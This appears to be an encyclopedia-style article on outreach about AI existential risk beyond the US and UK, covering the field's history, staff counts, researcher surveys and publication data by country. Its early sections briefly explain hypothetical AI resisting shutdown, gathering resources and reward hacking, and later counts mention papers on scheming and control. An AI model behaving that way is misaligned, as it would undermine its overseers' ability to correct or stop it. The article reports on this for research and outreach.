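# Outreach on AI existential risk outside the United States and United Kingdom

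## What the outreach is and where the field is based

Outreach on AI existential risk is the effort to introduce people to the arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. Most organisations that study this possibility are based in the United States or the United Kingdom, but most of the people who could do the research grew up, studied or work elsewhere.

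Outreach usually comes with training, mentoring and money, and together these are called field-building. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of an early Oxford centre, describes field-building as persuading other practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, writing research agendas, founding organisations and helping to direct funds to them.

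### The arguments, and two meanings of "AI safety"

The best-known illustration of the risk comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a machine far more capable than its builders, with the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to turn everything within reach into paperclips and to stop anyone who tried to interfere. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a machine can't pursue its goal while it is switched off, so a capable system might gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its builders had asked for. Bostrom also argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder.

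Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, identify a weakness in this reasoning, which assumes that the machine always acts to maximise a fixed measure of success. People don't do this, so general intelligence does not seem to require it, and it is an open question whether advanced AI will behave that way.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Burden et al. define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or group, up to humanity as a whole. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned concern about alignment into an engineering programme by dividing it into five problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the five, which include reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without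 doing the job, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people can no longer easily check.

"AI safety" is harder to define. In the broad sense, it covers all research on making AI reliable, robust, fair, explainable or secure. In the narrow sense, it means research aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, such as loss of control or dangerous capabilities. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds no consensus on where the boundary lies. It argues for the broad reading, under which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. It also argues that the boundary has practical effects because it influences who works together and whom governments treat as experts.

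The gap between the two senses is large. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 works on safety, found by searching two large publication databases and following citations from eleven influential papers. It sorts them into eight groups by the kind of risk they address. The largest group deals with noise and outliers in data, an ordinary reliability problem, while the smallest includes the few papers on existential risk. The review understates the narrow field because it leaves out online forums and most preprints, where a good deal of the existential-risk work appears. Still, most of the "AI safety researchers" counted from journal databases may never have thought about extinction.

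A researcher in São Paulo who makes medical image classifiers robust to bad data is already a safety researcher in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense is part of the talent pool for outreach. That pool consists of people who have the ability and training to do alignment research, or could soon acquire them, whether or not they have heard of the field.

### How the field settled in a few cities

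In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to build safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers. Within a few years it had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. The investor Peter Thiel became a key donor there, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

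Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, whose donation also supported a wider Oxford school for research on the coming century. The institute was initially set up for three years and in its early years had only three salaried researchers besides its director, but its reach was large for its size. Sandberg recounts that LessWrong, the forum where much of the alignment discussion still happens, grew out of a group blog the institute started in 2006. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded London company DeepMind, spoke at a conference in January 2011. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute closed in April 2024 and in its closing statement blamed "administrative headwinds" from the university's philosophy faculty.

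The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in Cambridge in 2012, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in Berkeley in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. DeepMind was already based in London when the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute there in 2023.

Donors reinforced the pattern. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and which backed AI safety work before almost anyone else. The movement's largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts that funder's AI grants since January 2024 at more than $205 million (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could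 turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The donors' origins made little difference. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who made a fortune from Skype, paid for a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

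The forums were in principle open to anyone, anywhere, but they ran in English and relied on reputation. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer must first earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the forums and the career advice that circulates alongside them as building the community as well as informing it. Its introduction describes a typical recruit as a computer science student at an American research university who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and ends up at a technology company.

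The main training programmes developed near the same offices. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with established mentors, is based in Berkeley. Proximity also affects hiring. Alex Altair, who runs a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that a known applicant is far easier to take on than a stranger: "They're literally a random person from the internet." Favouring known applicants is a sensible way to save time, but it disadvantages anyone whose contacts are in Nairobi or Jakarta. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born video creator who attended a Berkeley fellowship for people who make online content about AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer: "Being in San Francisco makes you realize who is not in the room."

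### How many people work in the field, and where

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed public headcount of the field. It gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy, governance and advocacy. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. For each one, McAleese used the team page, LinkedIn and published output to make what McAleese calls an intuitive guess. The list includes groups that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. This is close to the narrow sense, but the list also includes some companies that sell AI security and some institutes with a much wider remit.

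The published tables don't give locations, so the breakdown below places each entry in the country of its main office or host university, based on general knowledge of the organisations rather than a register. It leaves out three technical groups that had closed, and lists separately the organisations that work remotely, span more than one country or have no obvious base. "FTE" means full-time equivalents.

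| Main office | Technical entries | Technical FTE | Other entries | Other FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 380 | 20 | 172 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 143 | 10 | 146 |
| China | 1 | 10 | 4 | 35 |
| Rest of Europe, and Canada | 4 | 23 | 5 | 99 |
| No clear single base | 8 | 48 | 6 | 37 |
| Total | 66 | 604 | 45 | 489 |

By this estimate, American and British organisations employ about 87% of technical staff and 65% of other staff. Half of the 99 other staff in the fourth row work for the European Union's AI Office. None of the entries with a clear base is in India, Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

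The figures are approximate. They assign people to countries by their organisation's headquarters, so someone in an American company's London office counts as American. A few entries could be placed in more than one country. For example, the list places David Krueger's group in Cambridge, but Krueger is now a professor in Montreal. A handful of organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, appear in both halves of the list. The tables' totals are also slightly lower than those in McAleese's text, with 45 non-technical organisations instead of 49.

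A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI raised the more serious objection that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out academics who work on the subject full-time in ordinary computer science departments, as well as many Chinese groups, including some with "safety" in their names. The researcher also put the Center's technical staff at about 18, while McAleese's list has 10. McAleese accepted the general point and agreed that the total is a proxy for the size of the field.

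Some errors also make the count too high. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed as having 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But most of the corrections would raise the total. One reader of the LessWrong copy of McAleese's count noticed that the estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 version, and inferred that the present figure might be 50 to 100% too low. Part of that rise is an artefact of the new model, which assigns each organisation its current staff for every year since its founding and so puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This weakens the inference, though a true technical figure of 900 or more would not be surprising.

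The missing Chinese groups matter most for the geography. An English-language search by someone who knows the Anglo-American community will find that community best, so the 87% is probably too high, though nobody has measured by how much. Counts of publications by country are much less lopsided, largely because they include work on safety in the broad sense.

Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's estimate in 2026. If its growth rates (21% a year for technical staff, about 30% for the rest) held for another year, there would have been roughly 730 technical and 650 other staff by September 2026. These extrapolated totals carry over every omission in the original.

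### From hearing the arguments to holding a post

Between the talent pool and a research job lie four recruitment stages. A person has to hear the arguments, take them seriously, get trained, and find paid research work. Some people at each stage go no further, so the number who come out at the end is a product:

new researchers = pool × share who hear × share persuaded × share trained × share hired

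In an invented example, a country has 10,000 people who could do the work. One in five (2,000) hears the arguments, and one in ten of those (200) takes them seriously. A quarter of the 200 get training, and a fifth of those 50 find a post, so the country gains 10 researchers.

If a lecture tour doubled the audience to 4,000 and every later share stayed the same, the country would gain 20 researchers. But the later shares often can't stay the same, because they depend on a fixed number of places. If there are 50 training places and 10 jobs, 400 persuaded people compete for what 200 competed for before, the share trained falls from a quarter to an eighth, and the country still gains 10 researchers. If there are no jobs, it gains none, however large the audience. Adding 10 jobs to the original 10 would double the number of researchers without any more lectures, provided enough of the 50 trainees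 were good enough to fill them.

The model leaves out several effects. With more people to choose from, selectors may pick a better ten. The stages also affect one another, since a student who sees no job at the end may not bother with the training, or may find it easier to dismiss the argument. And some people skip steps by shifting the focus of an existing university post to alignment. Even so, there are signs that competition for places is growing at the later stages. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme's admission rate is now close to Harvard's.

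### What "outside the United States and United Kingdom" covers

Most people live outside the United States and United Kingdom, and the main bottleneck for outreach differs from place to place. In rich countries with strong universities, such as Germany, Japan, France or Canada, a student persuaded by the outreach can usually find a funded doctorate in machine learning, but finding a supervisor who works on alignment is harder. McAleese's list does include some organizations in such countries, among them LawZero in Montreal and research groups in Prague.

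China needs separate treatment because it has its own AI companies, universities and state funders, and a research literature partly in Chinese. A Chinese scientist can build a career in AI safety without going through an institution in Berkeley or London, which is one reason a count based on English-language websites would miss the work. Language, politics and the difficulty of cross-border contact are bigger obstacles there than a shortage of laboratories.

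Low- and middle-income countries are a World Bank grouping by national income that formally includes China, India, Brazil and most of Africa. Some authors prefer "Global Majority", meaning Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, or "Global South", which they use in much the same way. Outside China, low- and middle-income countries have a very large number of technically trained people but few local posts in the narrow field, so a recruit often has to win a place abroad, and then a visa, before starting work. National income is only a rough guide to which stage will stop someone, since an Indian engineer at a well-equipped institute in Bangalore may be better placed than a European at a small provincial university.

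## How far the arguments have reached researchers in other countries

Surveys are the main evidence on whether researchers have heard the arguments and whether they take them seriously, the first two stages of recruitment. Since 2016, survey teams have asked thousands of published AI researchers how well they know AI safety, how likely they think a catastrophe is, or what worries them most. The results are much more informative about the profession as a whole than about particular countries. Two of the surveys compare regions, but both group people by where they took their first degree, which is often not where they work now.

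### Not reached, or not persuaded

Suppose a computer-vision researcher in Jakarta ticks "not worried" on a questionnaire about AI and human extinction. The researcher may never have come across the arguments, may know only a poor version, such as a news story about robots that become conscious and attack their makers, or may know the arguments well and think they fail. A lecture could help in the first case, and a more careful lecture could help in the second. A researcher who has rejected the arguments on their merits doesn't need an introduction to them, and may be right.

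| Reason for low concern | What the person could tell an interviewer | Likely effect of a clear account |
|---|---|---|
| Never heard the arguments | Little or nothing about them | Concern may rise |
| Heard a poor version | A version that safety researchers wouldn't recognise | Concern may rise once the mistake is cleared up |
| Heard the arguments and rejected them | An accurate summary, and an objection | Little change |

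To separate these explanations, a survey has to measure familiarity and concern in the same people and record what they think the argument is. Presenting the argument and then asking again helps even more. Few surveys do all of this, and a figure for concern alone is compatible with every row of the table.

### Familiarity by place of study

The clearest and oldest comparison between countries comes from a survey that Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran in September and October 2019 and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of it. Of these, 284 rated their familiarity with AI safety research from 0 (had never heard of it before) to 4 (had worked on it).

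| First degree taken in | Mean familiarity (0 to 4) | Standard error | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.48 | 0.15 | 56 |
| China | 1.98 | 0.17 | 42 |
| Europe | 2.12 | 0.12 | 69 |
| Asia, including China | 2.16 | 0.11 | 98 |

The gap between American and Chinese degrees is 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.23 (√(0.15² + 0.17²), treating the two averages as independent). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.94. If the two groups were alike, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred.

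That gap would normally count as a real difference, but it is the largest in the table, and the largest of several gaps is sometimes noise. It is no longer statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing the United States, China and Europe with one another. The American lead over Europe (0.36, with a standard error of 0.19) falls just short of significance even without the correction. Asia also does not look like a single bloc. Without the 42 Chinese-educated respondents, the remaining 56 people in the Asian row average about 2.3, which is closer to the American figure than to the Chinese one.

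It's also unclear how much this has to do with extinction. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as work that makes systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Their examples included making algorithms interpretable and able to cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Someone who had spent years on such problems could have answered 4 without having read anything about loss of control. Only eight people, about 3%, chose 0.

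Only 12% of respondents worked in Asia, though 39% had taken a first degree there. So few did research in China that Zhang and colleagues dropped their answers from one comparison. The Chinese row therefore probably consists mainly of people who had emigrated and could have learned the arguments in places like California. Researchers who stayed in China might know the English-language safety literature less well, but the survey included too few of them to show this. It also included very few researchers in Africa and Latin America, since only about 2% of respondents, or around ten people, worked outside North America, Europe and Asia.

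In this sample, familiarity with AI safety research was a poor guide to whether someone thought it worthwhile. Overall, 68% wanted the research to get more priority. On a scale from −2 (much less priority) to 2 (much more), people with American degrees scored 0.09 higher than people with Asian degrees, after allowing for sex, workplace and other differences. The standard error was 0.20, so the data are compatible with no gap or a moderate one in either direction. An extra point of familiarity went with only about a tenth of a point more support.

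### Estimates of the risk

Researchers educated in Asia give higher odds of catastrophe than other researchers do, which suggests that the arguments do not simply lose influence with distance from Berkeley and Oxford. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had also run in 2016 and 2022. The survey team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues in 2022, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. The main question on extinction was what probability respondents gave to future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

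The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16%. The median was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for both the North American and European groups. Those educated in Asia also expected machines that could outperform people at every task to arrive 11 years sooner.

They were also more hopeful. In a separate question, respondents divided 100% among five possible outcomes of such machines, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median Asian-educated respondent put 15% on "extremely good" and 30% on "on balance good", while the North American medians were 10% and 25%. This fits with polls showing optimism about AI among the public in much of Asia. But the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both groups, so optimism is weak evidence that someone has dismissed the danger.

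The 10% figure deserves little weight. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in who replies can move a median from 5% to 10%, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the regional medians. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which different wordings led college graduates to give estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times apart. Their estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with probability, but probably not with estimating this kind of risk.

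Differences in response rates could also distort the comparison. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average recipient. Because those who replied gave higher estimates, AI Impacts infers that a representative sample would be slightly more worried. This assumes that the Asian-educated researchers who did not reply think like those who did, which is hard to check.

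The same survey roughly measured exposure by asking how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given it little or very little thought (the example for the lowest option was "I can't remember thinking about this") still gave a median extinction risk of 5%. For those who had thought about it a lot, the median was 9%. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about it more. Another table in the paper shows a far wider gap, with 71% of those who had thought about it a lot putting more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, but the paper also reports a median of 5% for the same group on the same question, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

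Researchers who had hardly thought about the risk still put it at 5% when asked, which suggests that people the arguments haven't reached aren't necessarily hostile to them. A 5% risk would be alarming in any other branch of engineering, but it is unclear whether these researchers would have raised the subject unprompted.

### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London (UCL) tested that by letting people name their own worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 authors who had posted AI-related papers to an online preprint server. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

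Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, or roughly 126, making it the sixteenth most common worry. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Alignment and control came up in 4.0%. Existential risk, alignment and control, and the smaller categories for human disempowerment and for superintelligent or sentient systems together account for about 10% of answers at most, and less if some answers fell into several of these categories.

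O'Donovan and colleagues see the result as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and in policy. They also object to the AI Impacts surveys, which they say treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty by making them name a probability. The complaint is reasonable, because a question about extinction, unlike an open question, puts extinction in the respondent's mind.

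But asking people what worries them most measures how they rank their concerns. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and a 95% chance of filling elections with fake videos could sensibly answer "misinformation". The results of the two surveys are closer than the views of the researchers who ran them. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, the spread of false information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme". Researchers can therefore give extinction a median probability of 5% even though only 3% of them name it as their main worry.

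Reports of the UCL survey's response rate also differ. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, while the UCL paper gives 7.6%. Of the people emailed, 7.6% (7,595) started the questionnaire, but usable responses came to only 4.3% (4,260), which seems to explain the difference.

The UCL survey is less useful for understanding outreach abroad than its sample suggests, because the paper doesn't break down respondents' worries by country or income group. Respondents reported working in 92 countries, and 714 (17% of the sample) worked in low- and middle-income countries. The paper compares men with women, companies with universities, and people who think human-level AI is inevitable with people who don't. Its only geographical check was on British researchers, whose views did not differ much from everyone else's.

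A finer breakdown would leave too few people in each group. About 60% of the 714 respondents were in China or India, which leaves some 290 for the other 45 low- and middle-income countries on the list, or about six each. If existential risk was as common a worry in those 45 countries as in the full sample, about ten people there would have named it. The questionnaire was in English, and the team drew its names from papers in English, so a scientist who publishes only in Chinese or Portuguese could not have been invited.

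Other surveys have the same gap. AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, drew on 475 responses from the field. Of these, 53% came from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe, which leaves at most about 40 from the rest of the world.

### Students at two Chinese universities

In April 2024, China Brief's *Survey* questioned, in Chinese, 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. It recruited students of all subjects through online forums that only current students can use, and paid each a small sum.

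The students were not very worried about extinction. When asked whether AI could eventually threaten the human race, 17% agreed, 64% disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure. The question was a little muddled because it asked how worried students were but took answers on a scale of agreement, and a student might think the threat is real without being worried about it. When the team asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

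The students recognised existential risk as a danger of AI, though they thought other things were more likely to kill everyone. When they ranked the risks of AI against one another, existential risk got the second-largest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance. Their putting AI at the bottom of the broader list is weak evidence that the arguments haven't reached Beijing, since China Brief notes that American adults did the same with a similar list in a 2023 poll.

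Half the students agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than people, and 64% rejected the idea of a threat to humanity. At least 14% of the sample, or around 140 students, must therefore have expected AI to surpass human intelligence and still denied that it would be a threat. Doubt that machines will become very capable can't explain their answer. The survey didn't ask whether they had heard the argument that capable systems would resist human control, so they may have considered it and found it weak, or they may never have heard it.

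Peking University students were more likely than Tsinghua students to think that AI would overtake people, even though Tsinghua is more focused on science and its students reported knowing more about AI. This is a small reason to doubt that technical knowledge alone persuades people.

The sample is weak evidence of what Chinese AI researchers think, since most of them are older and did not necessarily attend either university. Respondents also had to provide an account on the messaging service WeChat to get paid, which might have made them careful about political questions, though extinction is probably not a sensitive topic.

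### Separating ignorance from disagreement

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people about both their concern and their knowledge of the arguments, to find out whether low concern comes from not knowing them. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds came from academic researchers, about a sixth from industry, and some 9% from safety researchers. Most of these safety researchers were from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study.

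Respondents rated how well they knew several terms from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip machine that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it.) The alignment problem was much better known, though a third of respondents had at most heard of it.

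A test of vocabulary will make the arguments look less widespread than they are, because a researcher can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Unfamiliarity with jargon is also common in any specialised field, and 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in the theory of machine learning.

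People who knew the terms were more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The few safety researchers, who know the terms and are professionally concerned with the risks, could account for much of this correlation. People who find the risk plausible also have more reason to read about it.

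The AI Impacts survey provides better evidence on disagreement, because it asked some respondents for their views after showing them a summary of Stuart Russell's version of the argument, in which an advanced system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. However, respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

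Respondents had just read the summary, so the other 46% knew something of the argument, but they had either seen too little of it or were not convinced that it mattered much. Many in the majority accepted the problem but saw no special reason to work on it now. Similarly, 77% of Field's sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Outreach that brought more researchers to views like these might not lead any of them to work on the problem.

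The evidence that researchers dismiss the arguments because they have heard poor versions of them is mostly anecdotal. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent described AI that develops consciousness and tries to eliminate people "like many movies". A UCL respondent dismissed science fiction's rogue machines and said the real worry was human misuse. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely. These researchers have clearly heard some version of the worry and thought little of it, but somebody would have to ask them to explain it to find out whether they had heard a good one.

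Researchers may also set the arguments aside because they don't believe in human-level AI, and that disbelief can be informed. In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across the board) was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Only 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

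None of these results is broken down by country. They show that each of the three explanations holds for some researchers, and that many people fit none of them. The proportions in Lagos or Seoul could be quite different from those among NeurIPS authors.

### Measuring what exposure does

Field tested whether a short reading would change people's minds, as a clear account of the arguments ought to do if ignorance is the main obstacle. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Russell. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article on AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people, split among the four passages, reached the last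 part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

A longer event in the United States had a clearer result. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spent 13 minutes presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a questionnaire both before and after the event.

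The average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
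| Expert, by own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect roughly this pattern if newcomers had not met the arguments before and experts had already made up their minds. The groups started from similar estimates, so having more room to rise does not explain why newcomers' estimates rose more. The result in the expert row depends on two people who changed their answers, and could easily be due to chance.

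The study is weak evidence about AI researchers, though. These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and their median estimate beforehand was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The Harvard question also included the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which may have raised the figure. Most of the attendees worked outside universities or had retired. They answered a second time soon after hearing the speaker, who is one of the paper's two authors, and there was no comparison group. Their views were also not typical of the campus as a whole. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

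The design is cheap, however, and would work well in other countries. Organisers in Nairobi, São Paulo or Bangalore could run it in the department's usual language at a regular seminar, which people attend whatever the topic. Before the talk, each person would write a sentence or two on why some researchers think AI could cause extinction. The answers would show who had never heard the arguments, who had heard a garbled version and who could state them properly, which the big surveys don't show.

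Half the audience, chosen at random, would then hear the talk, while the other half heard one on something else. Everyone would answer the same questions that day and again three months later, when they would also report whether they had since read a paper on alignment or applied for any training. The main difficulty would be recruiting enough people. Estimates of extinction risk in the AI Impacts survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much variation, a simple comparison would need about 230 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference, or about 60 in each for the twelve-point change seen among Harvard's newcomers. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer would reduce the number needed, and several departments could pool their results.

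## How large the talent pool is and where it lies

Nobody keeps a register of people who could do alignment research, so estimates of the talent pool rely on proxies, such as counts of safety articles, conference authors or gifted young mathematicians. Countries rank very differently depending on the proxy. China leads on some and the United States on others, while India is either one of the world's largest producers of AI research or almost absent from it.

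### Articles on safety in the broad sense

The fullest count of AI safety articles by country comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at an American institution. That is about 21% of the total, which is therefore roughly 56,000.

| Author's workplace | Articles | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Citations per article | Articles in the most-cited 10% | Share of the country's articles in that 10% |
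|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19% |

France, Italy and Japan complete the top ten, with between 931 and 1,159 articles each.

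The fifth column comes from a second, much smaller country table, which ETO's *Documentation* says contains the most-cited 10% of articles from each publication year. The table's size is consistent with this, since its 1,643 American articles make up 30% of it, implying about 5,500 articles in all. The last column is the fifth divided by the second.

India published nearly sixteen times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, an increase of 1,481%. If growth was steady, its output rose from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024. On the same assumption, India had probably overtaken Germany (about 640) and the United Kingdom (about 590) by 2024, but was still well behind China (2,100) and the United States (2,500).

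Few researchers cite the Indian articles, and this is only partly because so many of them are new. Even when each article is compared with others from the same year, only 4% of India's are in the most-cited tenth. Citations depend on reputation and contacts as well as quality, so this low share is not a measure of ability, but it does suggest that the field's leading researchers don't notice most of this growth. Singapore, by contrast, has at most 931 articles, since it isn't among the ten countries with the most, but 165 of them (at least 18%) are in the most-cited tenth.

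These counts use ETO's broad definition of safety research, which includes explainability, fairness and bias as well as alignment. ETO labelled a sample of articles by hand, then built a classifier to imitate those judgements across all English-language AI research, so some of the 56,000 articles will be false positives.

The definition also excludes research agendas, surveys of researchers and most work on public policy. A lot of writing on existential risk takes one of those forms, so the count omits relevant work as well as being too broad.

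ETO also misses research that companies don't publish and articles without an English title or abstract, a gap that matters most for China. It credits an article to the country where the author works, so a Nigerian at Carnegie Mellon University adds to the American total. Because it counts articles, it can't show how many people wrote them.

The American share appears to fall quickly across ETO's successive editions. It was 40% in *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, and 30% in *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023. It is now 21%. China's share was 12% each time.

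Most of the latest fall is probably an artefact. In the previous edition, 30% of about 45,000 articles were American, or about 13,500. The new edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, a year of higher output, so the American number should have risen, but it fell by more than 1,500. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improved data on authors' affiliations, which could explain the change. The ranking of countries is safer to use than the exact shares.

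### Safety papers at the main conferences

A stricter count covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. For an open dataset, a language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers that the three accepted from 2019 to 2026. It labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. Fairness and ethics had separate categories, as did truthfulness, reliability and explainability, so the safety category is closer to the narrow sense.

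In 2019, 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3%) qualified as safety papers. The share rose to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, when 999 of 11,979 papers qualified. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. From 2019 to 2024, years that ETO's count also covers, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers, about one for every hundred articles on ETO's list. ETO also counts journals, smaller conferences and other published work, so the definition of a safety paper explains only part of that difference.

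Even these papers are mostly about present-day models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 papers, and training models to behave as intended accounts for 457. Another 584 deal with hostile inputs or with red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 9 are about control, meaning ways to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its operators. Conference proceedings undercount work on these last two topics because much of it appears elsewhere.

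Most of the authors seem to have no formal connection with the dedicated safety field. The team behind the dataset searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had such a tie, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the real ties, so the corrected figure for 2026 is about 17%.

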